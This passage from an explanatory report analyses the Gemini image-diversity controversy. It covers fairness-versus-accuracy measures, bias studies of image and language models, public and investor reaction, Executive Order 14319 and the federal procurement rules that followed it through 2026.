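Entropy, a measure of how evenly a set is spread across its categories, can be used to state the conflict precisely. It is the sum of each group's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. With four racial groups, entropy reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each group makes up 25% of the pictures, and it is 0 when all the pictures show one group. Dividing by the maximum gives a score from 0 to 1.

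A score near 1 might be right for a request for mechanics, which leaves race open, but the right score for medieval English kings is 0. If a developer sets the target at 1 for every request, three quarters of the kings will be wrong, and if the target is 0, all the mechanics will be from the same group. A compromise with 70% of pictures from one group and 10% from each of the other three scores 0.68, but three in ten kings will still be wrong and seven in ten mechanics will be from the same group.

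Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proved the general limit. For questions with k possible groups and one correct answer, a model that is right with frequency a can have an entropy score of at most

−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

The formula describes a model that divides its wrong answers equally among the other groups, which is the most even spread its accuracy allows. With four groups and an accuracy of 70%, the limit is 0.68, the same value as in the compromise above.

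The limit applies to a single set of questions that all have a correct answer. A system can avoid the conflict by sorting prompts first, then aiming for accuracy on kings and variety on mechanics. The sorting need not be perfect. If it misclassifies 5% of prompts, three quarters of the misclassified kings will be wrong, which is under 4% of all kings, and the mechanics will still score above 0.99 for evenness. The mostly white sports team would need its own target between the two.

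*FACT-OR-FAIR* also tests whether models can tell such cases apart. It uses 19 US statistics, such as unemployment and life expectancy, and asks six language models which group has the highest or lowest figure. It then describes individuals and asks, for example, which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted, where a fair model should favour no group. GPT-4o scored 75.09 out of 100 for factuality and 97.29 for fairness. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69.44 and 97.90.

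The four image models did much worse than the language models on factuality. DALL·E 3 scored highest of the four, at 44.37, and got 90.64 for fairness. On race alone, its factuality score was 30.33, where guessing would give 25. These results are only loosely relevant to requests for pictures of Vikings, because the test prompts asked for things like a portrait of a person "representing" the highest unemployment rate. The fairness score also measures whether a model treats every question alike, so a model that drew a man every time would get full marks for sex despite showing no variety. Still, the gap between the two kinds of model supports the idea of having a language model do the sorting.

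### The objection that history is not so simple

All of these tests require deciding in advance what counts as a correct image. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, object that there may be no clear line between prompts that should show a range of people and prompts that should not. People sincerely disagree about what a picture of the past should show, and those with power have shaped the historical record. They give the example of the musical *Hamilton*, which cast actors of colour as the Founding Fathers and was acclaimed by audiences.

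*Hamilton* is a weaker example than it appears because its audience knows that the casting departs from history, whereas software changed Gemini users' requests without telling them. The objection is stronger where the historical group was itself mixed. DivBench lists "roman legionary" among the prompts that imply a race, yet Rome recruited soldiers from Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. Friedrich and colleagues concede that their labels are only one of many valid ways to draw the categories.

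Shaw and colleagues prefer to show users the disagreement instead of settling it for them. Their "agonistic" interface, named after a political theory that treats conflict as a normal part of democracy, searches Wikipedia for controversies about the subject of a prompt. It offers several interpretations with reasons, and generates a picture only after the user chooses an interpretation. In a laboratory study, 29 people made collages with this interface and three others, one of which imitated Gemini by rewriting prompts for diversity. Participants described a picture they added as an expansion of their original idea 21% of the time with the agonistic interface and 7% with the Gemini-style one. They gave diversity as a reason for adding a picture 48% of the time with the agonistic interface and 28% with the Gemini-style one.

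The participants tended to reject the Gemini-style pictures as inauthentic or inaccurate, so accuracy mattered to them even in a study designed to question it. The study measured how much people reflected, but most users don't want a chatbot to make them reflect. Someone who needs a quick picture of a pope may not want to read five interpretations first. The design avoids the hidden rewriting of prompts, but a simpler product could do the same by showing users the changed prompt.

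### How newer image models behave

Tests of Google's more recent models mostly find the old bias toward white people rather than the overcorrection. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google calls Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in late January 2026. Each model generated 400 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people each model generated appeared white. Nano Banana produced more women than men, while GPT Image 1.5 produced more men than women.

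In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared generated pictures with US census data. They gave three models 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 pictures per prompt. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo or Flux Schnell did, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones, so the ranking depends on the measure. Mucher and colleagues decline to say what an unbiased model would look like, because that is a question of values. The census is a reasonable comparison for a surname in the United States, but much less so when a user in Lagos asks for "a person".

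These findings are consistent with Google having decided to weaken or drop its diversity intervention, but they don't prove that it did. Balestri used Google's service for developers, and the Gemini app may process prompts differently. Neither study included prompts for historical subjects, so neither shows whether Google's newer models depict popes and Vikings accurately.

Other companies' image models show the bias too, and newer models are not always less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 8,000 pictures generated by four generations of Stable Diffusion for 20 occupations. Of these, 76.4% showed men, and the widely used SDXL version was more skewed than both an older and a newer version.

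Researchers have also found ways to correct the bias inside the image model, without changing the prompt. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, which build a picture by passing it repeatedly through a stack of processing layers. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's sex or race, copied one layer's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the picture changed. A few layers accounted for most of the change. FairFlow adds a small learned adjustment at those layers, early in image generation, to push the picture towards a chosen group.

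The paper's fairness score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. The unmodified models averaged 0.128 and 0.148 over tests of sex, race and the two combined, and FairFlow raised these averages to 0.548 and 0.582. The pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before, and the adjustment added 0.056 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3.

FairFlow is a better tool than a crude prompt rewrite, but it targets the same even spread and would repeat Gemini's mistake if applied to medieval kings. Chen and colleagues suggest operators could adjust its strength for prompts where facts matter. They tested its effect on bias mainly with occupations and report no test on historical subjects.

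## Public trust and US federal policy, 2024 to 2026

In his memo of 27 February 2024, Pichai wrote that people trust Google's products because the company has always tried to make them helpful, accurate and unbiased. Hetzner thought Gemini might have damaged that image. But a loss of trust can mean that investors sell their shares, public figures turn against a company, or people stop using its products, and the evidence for each is very different.

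### Investors, critics and users

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4.4% on Monday 26 February, the first day of trading after Gemini's answers about Hitler and Stalin spread. The fall erased nearly $80 billion of the company's market value of about $1.8 trillion. The price slipped further in early March, but on 18 March it closed above its level before the fall, after Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks to put Gemini on iPhones.

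Gemini's errors may not fully explain investors' doubts about Google. Hetzner noted that the company already seemed to have lost its early lead in AI, as OpenAI had just demonstrated Sora, its video generator. Investors' doubts did not last. In May 2026, Fortune carried a Bloomberg story headlined "AI wins have Alphabet poised to become world's biggest company".

Commentators reacted more harshly than investors. Nate Silver called Gemini "among the most disastrous product rollouts in the history of Silicon Valley", and Musk blamed Krawczyk personally. Thompson argued in Stratechery that dominance with Windows had led Microsoft to underestimate the iPhone until a new chief executive changed its culture, and that dominance in search had similarly convinced Google that it should tell users what to believe. He wanted Google to remove employees who were pursuing a political programme, and the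 managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". Pichai remained chief executive and announced the reorganisations of April and October.

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Alphabet in March 2024 for documents about Gemini's content rules and any contact with the Biden administration over them. A year later he sent similar requests to 16 technology companies. He was concerned that the government had pressed companies to censor lawful speech, whereas Thompson blamed Google's own staff.

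There is much less evidence about users. No known survey covered Gemini shortly before and after the episode, so its effect on users' trust can't be isolated. Usage figures don't show the effect either, because Google was not publishing monthly user numbers for the chatbot in early 2024. Gemini had 350 million monthly users according to a figure that emerged in a US court in April 2025, and more than 750 million in the last quarter of 2025 according to Alphabet. Google attributed some of the growth to its image generator Nano Banana, which brought in millions of new users after its release in August 2025.

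The episode did not stop Gemini from growing, though it may have slowed it for a while. People use free products they don't fully trust, especially when a company builds them into phones and search pages.

### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening section describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a destructive ideology that harms AI. Its first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order names no company, but Gizmodo's *Can ‘MechaHitler’ Pass Trump’s Anti-Woke AI Test?* described the model as apparently Gemini.

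The order then mentions "another AI model" that would not celebrate the achievements of white people, and "yet another case" in which a model prioritized avoiding misgendering over preventing a nuclear apocalypse. Users had reported all three faults in Gemini in February 2024, though a reader of the order could easily think it describes three different products.

Agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) that developers have built according to two principles:

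- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

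A picture of a female medieval pope would fail the first principle. Secretly rewriting a user's prompt might fail the second, but could pass if Google showed the user the rewrite.

The order binds the heads of federal agencies and affects AI companies only through the contracts they sign. It does not regulate what Google offers the public or give private citizens a right to sue.

It is doubtful that the order covers image generators. It defines an LLM as a generative model that can produce "natural-language responses to user prompts". Imagen 2 falls outside that definition because it produces pictures, but the Gemini chatbot and the small rewriting model that Solana described fall within it. The order may therefore cover the software that caused the pictures but not the model that generated them. Newer models that return both text and pictures arguably fit the definition too.

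### Was Gemini "trained to prioritize DEI requirements"?

According to the order, the historical figures changed because the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This is partly right, since Google did tune Gemini to show a range of people, even where Biometric Update called a range "an objective mistake".

The rest of the claim is harder to support. It implies that Google weighed accuracy against diversity and chose diversity, but an oversight in the rewriting rule would have produced the same pictures. The main evidence for a deliberate choice is Solana's unconfirmed report of a warning before launch. The word "model" is also misleading if it means Imagen 2, which showed little diversity on its own.

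### The arguments over the order

The order sets out its supporters' case, which is that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but should not spend public money on models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". This is reasonable for a customer to want, because an agency that asks for a picture or a summary of the past needs it to be accurate, even if the errors would be well-intentioned. The order also directs officials to avoid "over-prescription" and lets companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or test results, so it does not impose a single approved set of answers.

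Critics doubt that anyone can define neutrality well enough to put it in a contract. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) accepts the two principles as good aims but argues that every model inherits bias from its data and design. Hickok, who works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, adds that LLMs have no mechanism for determining what is factual. That claim is too strong, since Wan and colleagues made DALL·E 3's pictures more accurate by having a language model look up the facts first. The objection is stronger for contested questions, such as whether a model should treat systemic racism as a fact, a theory or a dogma, because historical records can't settle them the way they can settle who the popes were.

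Gizmodo objects that the order's examples are one-sided. They leave out biases against people of colour, such as image generators that draw prisoners as Black and language models that attribute bad qualities to people who write in African American Vernacular English. Tests of newer image models have also mostly found that they depict too many white people.

The second principle makes this imbalance worse because it prohibits only judgments that developers "intentionally encode". A model may draw nearly every chief executive as a white man because of its training data, without anyone intending it. Correcting that skew is intentional, and the order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, so a cautious company might leave the skew alone.

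Critics also argue that the order promotes a political view of its own. It names one ideology as a dogma and lists concepts associated with it, including unconscious bias and intersectionality, but names none from the political right. Companies that want federal business therefore have a reason to adopt the administration's view of race and sex. Few would want to train a separate model for the government, so the models the public uses could change too. Jordan had a similar worry about the Biden administration. The disclosure option partly addresses this criticism, but only if officials apply the rules evenly.

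Musk's chatbot Grok is the obvious test of that. It had called itself "MechaHitler" and spread antisemitic conspiracy theories, yet its developer, xAI, won a Defense Department deal in the same month that Trump signed the order. Hickok's organisation and others later complained to the government that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust deniers' arguments. These examples are at least as serious as Gemini's depiction of a Black Viking. Hickok, a party to the complaint, wrote that as of March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use.

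### From the order to contract terms

Trump gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance for agencies. Its director issued it on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second.

The guidance requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test results; help for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters, fine-tuning by resellers, and tests that compare answers to paired prompts. This second list is much more relevant to Gemini because it covers the controls where the fault probably arose, and because users exposed the unequal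 refusals with paired prompts. But agencies don't have to ask for anything on the second list, and they need to follow the guidance for image generators only "where practicable".

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. New contracts must allow an agency to terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays to have the system removed. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

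Hickok found large gaps in this. Vendors test their own models, and users' complaints may go only to the vendor. Existing contracts can also keep their old terms for a long time. For example, xAI's 18-month contract, signed in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency, could run unchanged until March 2027.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, then wrote a standard AI clause. The first draft, in March 2026, called DEI an "ideological dogma" that AI systems may not be programmed to favour, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Companies objected to a revised draft that summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, whose objections included the draft's "unbiased AI principles".

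GSA conceded much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles," along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes its output substantially more biased or less truthful. GSA capped their liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

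In return, the government gained the power to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", which partly addresses Hickok's complaint about vendors testing themselves. But it can also test for "other factors determined by the Government" and suspend a model at any time, so officials have wide discretion over what counts as a fault. A company worried about political pressure may not find this much better than the draft.

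The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. A chatbot that generates images would probably qualify, but an image generator sold on its own might not.

The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. On 20 October, more than seven months after the deadline for updating agency rules, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials templates for writing the two principles into contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase.

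By early December 2026, no agency was publicly known to have suspended or ended a contract for violating the principles, and companies had mainly had to deal with paperwork. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

### Complaints about text in 2026

Accusations of political and racial bias continued, now mostly about Google's written answers. In March 2026, critics accused Gemini of flagging several Republican senators for hate speech but no Democrats. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) records the incident in an AI-generated summary, which is weak evidence that the accusation is true. In July, users compared Google's AI search answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and to the same question about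 a Black doctor. Google blamed the websites the answers drew on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026).

The opposite complaint came on 23 August, when the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches in French, "I am alone with an Italian" and "I am alone with an Algerian". *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) reports that the AI summary for the Italian recommended enjoying Italian charm, but added that the user should trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. The summary for the Algerian gave the police phone number in its second sentence.

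The video showed the summaries at the top of Google's search results, although French media widely attributed the answers to the Gemini chatbot. Saliou's outlet, Next, so tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three chatbots seemed to favour the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, and all three presented "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous. Google's competitors therefore shared the fault, as Meta's image generator had shared Gemini's in 2024.

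The pattern also appeared in English, where Euronews (2026) reports that a search about being alone with a Briton produced a suggestion to make tea, while searches about people of Indian or Pakistani descent produced emergency numbers. Like the tests of Gemini's refusals, these comparisons change one word at a time. Order 14319 would do little about the unequal answers even in a federal contract, because nobody has suggested that Google intended them.

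Google conceded that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). Google also pointed to the word "alone" in the searches, but the search about the Briton included that word too.
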